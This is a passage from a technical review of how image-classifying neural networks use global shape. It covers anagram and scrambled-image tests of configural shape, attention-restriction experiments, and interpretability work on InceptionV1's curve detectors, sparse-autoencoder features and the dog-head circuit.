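Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette, such as a turtle seen from above, changes nothing, and that plain black shapes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. The flip also leaves each half intact, so a network could recognise the bear from the way its ears, forehead and snout fit together in the upper half, whichever way the legs face.

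### Finding the original among scrambled copies

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, used photographs instead. For each of 2,400 ImageNet images, they made two scrambled copies with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local features but rearranges them. The task was to pick the odd one out of the three images, which was the original. Thirty-two people saw each set for 0.8 seconds and had 2 seconds in total to answer.

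For a network, the program takes the final-layer features $F_i$ of each image and computes the average distance from the other two:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(1 - \frac{F_i \cdot F_j}{\|F_i\|\,\|F_j\|}\right)$$

The image with the largest average distance to the other two counts as the network's answer. If the original is 0.4 away from each copy and the copies are 0.2 apart, the original's average is 0.4 and each copy's is 0.3, so the answer is correct. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

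| Observer | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, stylised images only | 52.6% |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 54.8% |
| ViT-B, DINO (no labels) | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder (no labels) | 93.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on scrambled images | 98.6% |

The network trained on stylised images has a strong shape bias but did worse on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50. Wen and colleagues conclude that its shape bias comes mainly from local details, such as an owl's eye, that remain when the style changes. Some of its lower score may come from unfamiliarity with the test images, since it was trained only on stylised ones. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs plus some stylised images scored 73.3%.

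Wen and colleagues trained the network in the last row with 1,000 extra classes, one for the scrambled version of each ordinary class. Its result shows the main weakness of the test. Each trial sets one real photograph against two synthetic images, so a network can pass by detecting traces of the synthesis, without comparing distant parts of the object. The researchers argue against this with maps showing that the trained network responds to most of the owl, but these maps are only examples. For people, they added occasional trials with two photographs and one scrambled image, so that looking for the photograph would not always work. They also acknowledge that in a small proportion of the scrambled images the object is hard to distinguish from the background.

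Traces of the synthesis could also help explain why the masked autoencoder beat people. This kind of network learns by filling in hidden parts of images, which encourages it to represent fine detail. In a related test in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), networks trained without class labels again did better, including a convolutional masked autoencoder. Fine-tuning these networks to classify images made them much less sensitive to the scrambling.

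### Making two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues wanted two images with the same local content, neither of which was a scrambled version of a real object. They adapted a technique for making optical illusions with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in an image and removing some of it. A text prompt guides each estimate. In this study, each prompt described one of nine animals painted in black on a grey background.

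For a wolf and an elephant, the process starts with a single image of noise, 64 pixels wide, and a random reordering of its 4 × 4 pieces. At every step the diffusion model makes two estimates. One is for the image as it stands, with the prompt for a wolf, and the other is for the image with its pieces reordered, with the prompt for an elephant. The program returns the second estimate to the original order and combines the two:

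$$\hat\epsilon \propto \epsilon(z, c_{\text{wolf}}) + \Pi^{-1}\big[\epsilon(\Pi z, c_{\text{elephant}})\big]$$

where $z$ is the current image, $\epsilon$ is the estimated noise, $c$ is the prompt, $\Pi$ reorders the pieces and $\Pi^{-1}$ puts them back. The program then removes some of the combined noise and repeats the process.

One piece might lie at the top left of the wolf and at the bottom right of the elephant. The wolf estimate may push it towards the tip of an ear, and the elephant estimate towards the edge of a foot. Because each step follows both estimates, the piece ends up as a dark, tapering patch that can serve as either. A second round of diffusion enlarges the picture to 256 pixels, which makes each piece 64 pixels wide. Reordering the pieces of the finished picture gives the other animal.

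### A score that requires both answers

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. For $N$ pairs, with images $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ and correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$,

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

where $f$ is the network's answer. With nine animals to choose from, a random guess is right 1/9 of the time, and two independent guesses are both right 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the time, or 1.2%.

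A network that responds only to the collection of pieces does worse than guessing. The collection is the same in both images, so such a network must give the same answer to both. The correct answers differ, so at most one of them can match, and the score is exactly zero. The network could still be right about half of the individual images, which is why the score counts pairs. (The argument assumes that the pieces only change places. The formal definition in Doshi and colleagues says so, but one passage also mentions rotating them, and a rotated piece could look different to a network.)

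Networks can also score above 1/81 (about 1.2%) without recognising the arrangement. Suppose the pieces of a pair suggest both a wolf and an elephant, and small irrelevant differences between the two images randomly determine which answer the network gives for each. The network would then get both right in a quarter of the pairs. A low score well above 1.2% is therefore ambiguous, but a score of 60% or more is hard to reach this way.

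The nine animals give 9 × 8 = 72 ordered pairs of different animals, and the main test has 72 anagram pairs, or 144 images. Each anagram pair counts for 1.4 percentage points, and the reported scores are all multiples of 1/72, apart from rounding. A model guessing at random would get about 0.9 of the 72 pairs right on average.

| Network | Training | Pairs correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1 | 1.4% |
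| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 56 | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 vision transformers are the same size and have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% for the supervised one and 75.0% for SigLIP), but SigLIP gets 39 more pairs right. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use global arrangement when local features don't determine the answer. ResNet-50 and the supervised transformer differ by only five pairs, which is too few to mean much by itself.

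People saw each image for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of visual noise, and chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a reference line but don't give the number, and they say the best networks approach it.

They later made 1,440 new pairs and tested all 86 networks again. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the original ones, so the large differences between networks do not depend on the particular 72 pairs.

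### Shape bias and the anagram score

Three methods raise shape bias without much improving the anagram score: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and sparse activation, which lets only the most active units in a layer pass on their values. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlate at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the other.

For this comparison, Doshi and colleagues changed the usual shape-bias ratio to reflect how often a network recognises the shape at all. With $n_s$ shape answers and $n_t$ texture answers to $n$ images, their measure is

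$$\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n}}$$

Kim and colleagues give an example of two networks that both have a shape bias of 80%. The network that names the shape in 8% of images scores 0.25 on this measure, and the one that names it in 80% scores 0.80. Even with this correction, a network's shape bias often doesn't match its anagram score.

*Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found much the same with a different measure. It compared a network's features for a photograph with its features for altered versions. The resulting index, which effectively runs from 0 to 1, is high if the features change little when the whole image is moved, rotated or resized, but change a lot when its pieces are shuffled.

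| Change in training or design | Change in shape bias | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised images, ResNet-50 | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-50 | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Diffusion-guided training, AlexNet | +0.382 | +0.045 |
| Sparse activation | +0.468 | −0.05 |

Unlike the index, the anagram score does not depend on shuffled photographs, so the agreement between the two tests strengthens the conclusion that shape bias and sensitivity to global arrangement are different.

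The effect of sparsity is less settled. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* reports that sparse activation restored sensitivity to scrambling in networks that had lost it during fine-tuning, while Doshi and colleagues found no benefit in AlexNet and VGG-16. The two studies used different networks and tests, so their findings may not conflict.

The anagram score also predicts performance on other tests better than shape bias does:

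| Test | Correlation with anagram score | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy images | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object over its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Reliance on Fourier phase, which records where edges lie | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Range of spatial detail needed for recognition | 0.83 | 0.55 |

These correlations don't show that using global arrangement causes the other abilities. The networks with the highest anagram scores are mostly recent transformers trained on much larger collections of images, and either the architecture or the extra data could improve several results at once. Many of the 86 networks are also closely related, including eight versions of DINOv2, so they provide less independent evidence than 86 unrelated networks would.

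### Limiting how far patches can exchange information

In a vision transformer, researchers can block the exchange of information between distant parts of an image without changing the rest of the network. DINOv2-B/14 divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. It also has a class token, an extra list of numbers that combines information from all the patches into a summary of the image for the classifier.

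Doshi and colleagues changed one layer at a time so that each patch received information only from patches within one or two steps, counting horizontally and vertically. In another condition, each patch received information only from patches further away. The class token could always draw on every patch. Restricting a middle layer to nearby patches greatly changed the class token and substantially lowered the anagram score. The same restriction mattered less in early and late layers, and blocking nearby patches had little effect in any layer. In the supervised ViT-B/16, whose score was already low, blocking distant patches did less damage.

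However, the two restrictions remove very different numbers of patches. Away from the edges of the image, only 13 of the 256 patches are within two steps of a given patch, including the patch itself. The nearby-only condition therefore removes about 95% of the patches, and the distant-only condition removes about 5%. Limiting each patch to 13 distant ones would make the comparison fairer by separating the effect of distance from the effect of having less information. Testing ordinary photographs under the same restrictions would also help show whether the damage is specific to arrangement.

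A further experiment blocked exchange between distant patches in all layers before a given point, or in all layers after it. In all four sizes of DINOv2 tested, the class token changed most when the blocked layers included the middle ones, and later layers could not make up for the loss. This supports the idea that the middle layers have a special role, regardless of exactly how much distance matters.

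How a transformer represents position also affects its anagram score. The standard ViT-B/16, which adds a learned code for each location in the grid, scored 23.6%. Other versions encode the offset between two patches, such as "three to the left and one up". One of these scored 38.9%, and four versions that use rotary position embedding scored between 48.6% and 52.8%. All of these networks learned from labels, so ordinary supervised training can produce a fairly high anagram score, at least in a transformer with a suitable design.

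Doshi and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to training that links local views to global ones. DINOv2 trains one network on small crops to match the output of another that receives larger crops of the same image. In training on captioned images, the caption often describes more than any one crop contains. Doshi and colleagues consider training a network to fill in hidden pixels insufficient by itself, although masked autoencoders, which are trained this way, had excelled in Wen and colleagues' test. The explanation is plausible, but the networks they compared also differ in their training images and other details.

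### From shared pieces to a shared category

Convolutional networks have no attention to block, so Doshi and colleagues also measured how similarly each layer represents the two images in a pair. They used 60 pairs of each of three kinds: anagrams, which share their pieces but show different animals; pairs with different pieces and different animals; and pairs with different pieces but the same animal. If a strict bag-of-features model computed each feature from within a single piece, the summed features of the two images in an anagram pair would be identical.

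In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, the anagram pairs were the most similar, as expected if the features described local content. Just past the middle of the network, pairs showing the same animal began to stand out, and by the later layers they were more similar than the anagrams. At the end of the network, images that shared all 16 pieces were no more similar than images that shared none.

ResNet-50 did not show this change. Anagram pairs remained the most similar in every layer, and showing the same animal increased similarity only slightly at the end. This makes it less likely that ResNet-50's 12 correct pairs reflect a strong general ability to use arrangement, though 12 is still more than the one pair expected from guessing.

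The pattern extends to the other networks. In the final layer, the anagram score correlates at 0.80 with the extra similarity between images of the same animal and at −0.70 with the extra similarity between images that share pieces. Part of this is expected, because a network whose features separate the animals well will also name more of them correctly. The comparison also indicates where in the network the separation appears.

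### Seams, cropping and paintings

Reordering the pieces creates new local features where they meet. An edge that continues the contour of a neighbouring piece in the wolf may form part of an ear in the elephant. A network could identify both animals from these features without using the arrangement of the whole object.

The BagNets test the simplest version of this explanation. The networks' input is the middle 224 × 224 pixels of each picture, where the seams lie 48, 112 and 176 pixels from the edge. Of BagNet-33's 24 patch positions in each direction, 12 avoid the seams, so 12 × 12 = 144 of its 576 patches lie wholly inside a piece. The other three quarters contain part of a seam, yet BagNet-33 identifies both animals in only 4 of 72 pairs, so junction features that fit within 33 pixels are evidently not enough for it to tell the animals apart reliably.

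This control doesn't rule out somewhat larger features. Two neighbouring pieces together span up to 128 pixels and could form a complete head. A network that recognised heads of that size would combine pieces correctly without relating the head to the legs. Farahat and colleagues' scrambling experiments suggested that convolutional networks use arrangements at roughly this intermediate scale. A BagNet with patches at least 77 pixels wide would be a stronger control, as would anagrams with more and smaller pieces.

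SigLIP ViT-B/16 provides another check. All three seams fall exactly between its 16-pixel-wide patches, so it can detect a junction only by combining information from different patches. Features inside a single patch therefore can't explain its 77.8%, but comparisons between neighbouring patches could.

Because of cropping, the two images don't have exactly the same content. Each image is 256 pixels wide, and cropping it to the central 224 removes 16 pixels from each side. The four inner pieces stay whole, but the corner pieces lose 44% of their area. Since most pieces change places between the two images, each image loses different pixels. A network that uses only the collection of pieces could therefore score above zero, but only if the missing pixels shifted its prediction to the right animal in both images. The low BagNet scores suggest that this rarely happens.

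The painted style is a more serious concern. ResNet-50 learned from photographs, while networks that learn from captioned web images have probably seen many drawings and paintings. Requiring two correct answers magnifies any difference in how well the networks recognise the style. If errors on the two images were independent, a network that recognised 41% of single images would score 17%, and one that recognised 88% would score 77%. These are close to the scores of ResNet-50 and SigLIP. Doshi and colleagues reply that even networks with low scores can classify single anagram images, so style alone can't explain the failures. The high similarity of anagram pairs in ResNet-50 also suggests that it relies on the pieces. But each network's accuracy on single images would show how much of its failure comes from arrangement and how much from style.

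The networks also produce answers in different ways. Most output a logit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the program takes the highest logit among each animal's classes. Lizards have 11 classes and frogs only three, so lizards have more chances to produce a high logit. SigLIP instead compares the picture with the names of the nine animals. This difference can't be the main reason for the gap, because EVA-CLIP used an ImageNet classifier and got as many pairs right as SigLIP.

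Doshi and colleagues add that a diffusion model can make only the kinds of anagram it has learned to generate. All the categories are animals, and the test doesn't examine how a network represents the arrangement of details within a part. The test also measures whether a network can use global arrangement when the pieces alone aren't enough to identify the category, not how much the network relies on global arrangement in ordinary photographs.

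### Other tasks and later tests

A low anagram score doesn't mean that convolutional networks can't learn arrangement. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024) trained networks to identify patterns made of letters, using either the local elements or the relations between them. The networks that learned spatial relations were more robust to rotation, changes of size and unfamiliar elements. When both cues were available, the networks relied mainly on spatial relations. This fits the results of Hermann's group with large letters made of small ones, and it suggests that ImageNet training does too little to make convolutional networks learn the same strategy for objects.

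Face recognition does reward sensitivity to the arrangement of parts, since every face has the same parts in roughly the same places. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested an Inception network and a ResNet trained on faces. Both detected changes to a face's layout as well as to its features. However, small differences in spacing are enough to distinguish two people, so this is not quite the ability needed to recognise a wolf from its overall form.

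Research on people suggests that the brain also processes arrangement separately from local contours. In *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025) attribute the processing of arrangement to a mechanism that starts late and probably lies in the right temporal cortex.

*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, May 2026) reported a way to separate the information about position in a network's features from the information about content. In networks with high anagram scores, the spatial layout of the patches remained intact into the deeper layers, while the features describing each patch included more information about its surroundings. Wen and colleagues had found something similar when they trained a small network to predict a patch's location from its features. The prediction became harder in deeper layers of all the transformers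 they tested, but much more so in the one trained on labels than in the masked autoencoder. Without position information, a network cannot easily detect whether the ears are above the eyes.

*GestaltBench* (2026) extends this line of testing to vision-language models. Each image contains a word, phrase or person that people can recognise, spread over local cues that do not reveal it on their own. A model earns credit only if it names that word, phrase or person.

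## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Researchers can test a network by showing it anagrams, shuffled photographs or cue-conflict images and recording its answers. They can also read its weights to work out what it computes. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI did this for InceptionV1, a 2014 network also called GoogLeNet. They looked most closely at a family of ten neurons that detect curves.

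### Why curves

Most researchers accept that the first layer of an image classifier contains edge detectors, but they disagreed much more about whether later layers contain neurons for recognisable things such as ears or wheels. The texture findings were one source of doubt. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah lists the cue-conflict paper by Geirhos's group among the sceptical literature. Olah and colleagues report that many people had come to believe that networks recognise only texture.

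Curves are slightly more complex than edges and simpler than object parts, but they are hard for classical computer vision to find in ordinary photographs. They are easy to draw, so researchers can test a supposed curve detector on the curves they choose. The curve-detecting neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, close enough to trace every connection back to the image. Training does not directly reward curve detection, since the labels are names such as "tabby" and "tench".

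In a convolutional network, a "neuron" usually means one filter that the network applies at every position. The ten curve neurons are in mixed3b, which the OpenAI group counts as the fifth layer. Each responds most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, such as the top or lower left of a circle.

### The evidence on one neuron

Most of the detailed tests used neuron 379 of that layer, written 3b:379. The group began with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts the pixels of an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the program was also rewarded for producing varied images. Everything in such an image is there because it raises the neuron's response, so curves cause the neuron to fire. But the method finds only the strongest stimuli, and other things might still excite the neuron weakly.

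The group therefore tested the neuron on ImageNet photographs, and it fired on about 11% of them. It responded most strongly to curves like the one in the visualisation, and more weakly to curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Straight lines and images without arcs mostly left it close to its threshold. Curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation inhibited it most.

Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to the response by multiplying its activation by the connecting weight. Before the network sets negative totals to zero, a neuron's value is a weighted sum plus a constant, so these contributions account for it exactly, much as patch scores do in BagNet. The contributions showed that the neuron was responding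 to the curves in the clocks.

Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, sorting them into curves in the preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and images without a curve. The groups separated clearly by activation. Some images he had labelled as having no curve still excited the neuron, and a picture of the previous layer's contributions revealed faint curves he had missed. The picture is weaker evidence, because such pictures are built from the network's own line and curve features and might show a curve where a person would see only noise.

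Strong responses are rare, so the group also measured how much of the neuron's output comes from curves. An activation $a$ with probability $p(a)$ contributes $a \cdot p(a)$ to the average output, so one response of 300 counts as much as thirty responses of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

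The neuron's positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution. In an exact exponential distribution, responses more than three times the average strength make up 5% of all responses and 20% of the total activation. Most of the activation that later layers receive from this neuron therefore comes from weak or moderate responses, which indicate a curve less reliably than strong ones do.

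### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

When the group rotated photographs that excited one of the ten neurons, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation responded instead. This suggests that the neurons detect the same feature at different orientations.

Drawings allowed finer control, and the best ones raised the response of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. The neuron responded to a wider range of orientations when the curve was tighter, as expected, because a tight arc turns through more directions. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in had little effect on its response.

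The neuron was shown sharp corners to test whether it needs a curve or just some edges at suitable angles. It responded when one side of the corner lay along the preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole corner resembled the curve. Its maximum response rose with each step as the corner was gradually rounded. So edges and corners excite the neuron partially, but smooth curves excite it most.

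In the same experiments, barely visible changes to a drawing's orientation or curvature could shift the neuron's response by several standard deviations. The researchers varied only these two properties, and they expect that changing individual pixels could disrupt the neuron even more. They found similar instability in neurons as early as the second layer.

Curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks around a clock face. Nobody has established why. This response may help the network detect spoked wheels or fur, or it may be a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors. If fur is the reason, even these neurons do not completely separate shape from texture.

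### How the network builds a curve

The first layer, conv2d0, contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles. These filters come in pairs, one for a dark-to-light edge and one for the reverse. The next layer, conv2d1, combines these pairs, so its neurons respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Neurons in conv2d2 join edges into short lines and tiny curves, and mixed3a contains larger but still imperfect curve detectors. The full curve detectors in mixed3b combine these early curves with lines.

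An earlier detector excites a curve neuron when it finds a line or curve tangent to the neuron's preferred curve at that point. For a curve shaped like the top of a circle, the tangent lines are horizontal at the top, rising on the left and falling on the right. Early curve detectors with a similar orientation excite the neuron all along the curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it.

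A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one, with one weight for every relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights themselves form the shape of the curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The following invented grids show the pattern for the top of a circle and, after a quarter turn clockwise, for its right side:

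$$
W_{\text{top}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & 2 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
\qquad
W_{\text{right}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Suppose the early detector for the top of a circle has the value 1 wherever it fires. With $W_{\text{top}}$, three images give these results:

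| Where the early detector fires | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| At five positions along the arch | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| At five positions in the middle column | −1 + 2 − 1 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| At all 25 positions, as in a texture of small arches | 5 × 2 − 10 × 1 | 0 |

The first two images contain the same number of early curves and differ only in where those curves are. A curve detector is sensitive to these positions, so it is not a bag of features within its own window. The third image shows one use for the negative weights. The OpenAI group found that the real neurons weakly inhibit parallel lines beside the curve, apparently to distinguish a single contour from a repeating texture.

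Inhibition from the opposite orientation also removes an unwanted response. The early curve detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, but the full detectors in mixed3b do not. Suppose one early detector responds with 10 to its preferred curve and 3 to the opposite one, and another does the reverse. If a full detector gives them weights of +1 and −1, the first curve produces 10 − 3 = 7. The opposite curve produces 3 − 10 = −7, which the network sets to zero.

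The ten neurons share one pattern, rotated from one neuron to the next, so anyone who understands one neuron largely understands the others. The earlier layers have this symmetry too, and it reduces the amount to explain about fiftyfold.

The explanation is still a simplification. InceptionV1 connects these neurons in stages. It compresses the maps of mixed3a with 1 × 1 filters, sets negative values to zero, and then applies 5 × 5 filters. The published grids combine the two sets of weights by multiplication and leave out the zeroing of negative values. Each curve neuron has thousands of these combined weights, 25 for each of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues say they do not know what many of the smaller ones do, though they saw no sign of a second cause of firing. The small weights could still matter in combination, and they might contribute to the neuron's unstable response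 to drawings.

### A hand-written copy

If the explanation is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network, with weights based on the researchers' understanding of the algorithm rather than on training. According to Olah, it reimplements hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. The program could be short, even with around 50,000 weights to fill in, because the same few patterns recur at different angles.

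When shown drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the hand-written neurons responded much like the trained ones. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, compares the procedure to how biologists explain a mechanism, by taking it apart, finding what each part does, and then trying to reassemble it. He concludes that the copy's behaviour confirms the analysis of this part of InceptionV1.

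The copy confirms that lines, early curves and opposing inhibition are enough to produce the neurons' response to simple drawings, but it is less robust than the original to changes in colour and texture. In a photograph, a curve may be the edge of a striped cat against a patterned sofa, and the trained neurons have to detect it despite both patterns. The hand-written network therefore reproduces the geometry of curve detection better than the separation of shape from texture, which matters more to the debate about texture bias. A harder test would be to replace the trained neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measure the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

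### Curve detectors spread over several neurons

The ten neurons cover curve orientations unevenly, with two large gaps near one end of the range and smaller gaps opposite them. Some other neurons in the layer respond to curves in two very different orientations, and these "double curve" detectors partly fill the gaps.

Double curve detectors suggest that the network stores some features in combinations of neurons, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. It is a second, smaller network that learns to write the activations $x$ of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

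$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons, $f_i(x)$ is its strength for the current image, and $b$ is a constant. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the part of mixed3b that uses 5 × 5 filters, where most of the curve neurons are. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the family by responding to curves at orientations that had no neuron.

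The autoencoder also split one of the double curve neurons into three main features, one for a curve in each of the two orientations and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an error by the autoencoder. When she increased the penalty, it became weaker and the two single curve features became stronger, which supports her suspicion. The result also shows that the features depend partly on the method's settings. Gorton presents her findings as examples, not a systematic survey. In a later experiment on the whole layer, she found that even the most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight on neurons with 5 × 5 filters.

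The OpenAI researchers had sorted neurons into families by hand in *Zoom In* and related articles. Gorton (2024) partly automated this in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. She trained a model similar to a sparse autoencoder on the activations for 32 versions of each image, consisting of the original and its rotated and mirrored copies. The model's features fell into clusters that largely matched the families. The method also distinguished curves from lines by their symmetry, because a line feature repeated after half a turn while curve features repeated only after a full turn.

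Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that counting separate curve detectors is a mistake. They grouped directions into blocks so that a single feature could vary in several dimensions. One block covered curves of every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. The known neurons and Gorton's features each responded to a section of that loop.

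They then broke the loop down into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per turn. These three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. A toy calculation shows how a neuron could read a narrow range of orientations from them. If $\theta$ is the angle between a curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, and the neuron adds the three waves equally, its response is

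$$\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$$

The sum of the waves is 3 at the preferred orientation and falls to 0 at 45 degrees. Beyond that it is negative or very close to zero. A neuron that relied on only the first wave would respond to curves up to 90 degrees from its preferred orientation. One that relied mainly on the second would respond again at 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues suggest this is why some curve-detecting neurons do so.

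On this view, there are ten curve detectors because of how InceptionV1's neurons happen to divide a continuous range. The tests on 3b:379 still show what that neuron does, but the network's representation of curves extends beyond the family of neurons that the OpenAI group studied.

### Curves in other networks

Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They describe this evidence as anecdotal because they had not compared the weights in detail.

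Vision transformers seem to have curve detectors too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find curve features in an early layer of a transformer. Each feature preferred one angle, and together they covered the full range. For a feature that detects the upper half of a curve, the study traced a sequence much like InceptionV1's. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and line and curve detectors together feed a more complex curve detector.

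This match is only approximate. The method estimates how strongly one feature influences another and averages the features over all image patches. It therefore shows that lines contribute to curves, but not whether they must lie along the curve to do so, as in InceptionV1's 5 × 5 grids. A transformer also divides the image into fixed squares before it detects anything. The same study found a corner detector in the first layer that worked only when the corner was suitably placed within one square rather than split across several.

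### How much of the image a curve detector covers

The receptive field of 3b:379 follows from the general formula. Six layers widen it: the 7 × 7 filters of the opening layer, a 3 × 3 pooling layer, the 3 × 3 filters of conv2d2, another 3 × 3 pooling layer, and then up to 5 × 5 filters in mixed3a and again in mixed3b. The opening layer and both pooling layers have stride 2, so

$$r = 1 + 6 + 2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 8 + 4\cdot 8 = 91$$

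The neuron can therefore respond to at most 91 × 91 pixels, and its effective window is probably smaller. The next table compares this window with BagNet's patches. The table's last two columns describe an arc with a 60-pixel radius that crosses the window from side to side. The bend is the distance from the middle of the arc to the straight line joining its ends.

| Window | Share of a 224-pixel image | Part of the circle visible | Bend |
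|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 16° | 0.6 pixels |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 32° | 2.3 pixels |
| 77-pixel BagNet | 12% | 80° | 14 pixels |
| Curve neuron | 17% | 99° | 21 pixels |

InceptionV1's curve neurons respond to curves that are mostly too large for BagNet-33 to detect, because the part of such a curve that fits in one BagNet-33 patch is almost straight. BagNet-33 could detect tighter curves, such as the edge of an eye, but the curve neurons are good evidence that a standard network combines edges over longer distances than BagNet-33 can.

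The curve detectors are also evidence against the idea that networks like InceptionV1 detect only texture, since these neurons respond to a contour largely regardless of its colour and surface. Yet in the original cue-conflict experiment, InceptionV1 was one of the networks that classified images by texture more often than by shape, so a network can have good curve detectors and still be biased towards texture.

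A curve is a local feature by BagNet's definition, because a patch of the image is enough to detect it. A circle with a radius of 60 pixels is 120 pixels wide and doesn't fit into the neuron's window. The neuron can detect an arc, but it has no information about whether the arc continues into a plate, a wheel or a cat's back. The window covers less than half the area of an average-sized ImageNet object.

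One could turn this part of InceptionV1 into a bag-of-features model by removing every layer after mixed3b, averaging each neuron's map over the image, and training a linear layer to predict the class from the averages. Apart from effects at the image's borders, the new network would add up evidence from 91-pixel patches and ignore their positions. Its curve detectors would keep the same weights, so they would show the same rotating patterns and the hand-written copy would match them equally well. A classifier can therefore contain an orderly curve circuit without ever relating a cat's ears to its legs.

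## Circuits for whole objects, and whether the output uses them

Some circuits deeper in InceptionV1 relate the parts of an object to one another. Olah and colleagues describe one for dog heads and one for cars. There is much less evidence on whether the network's final answer depends on such circuits.

### Dog heads and cars

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. Three of them contain two mirrored sets of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other at each step. The circuit ends in neurons that combine both sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

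Some intermediate neurons detect a head together with a neck, and they respond to the head only on the correct side, which is left of the neck for a left-facing dog. Position also matters in the final step, where the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre of the window. This brings the two snouts to the same point.

Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have detected dog heads more simply, by looking for "a jumble" of eyes, fur and snout. They were surprised that training had found a way to treat the two directions separately. This invented example shows how the results can differ. Each direction's neuron subtracts the evidence for the other direction, and negative totals become zero:

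| Evidence for a left-facing head | Evidence for a right-facing head | Left neuron | Right neuron | Combined | Jumble detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

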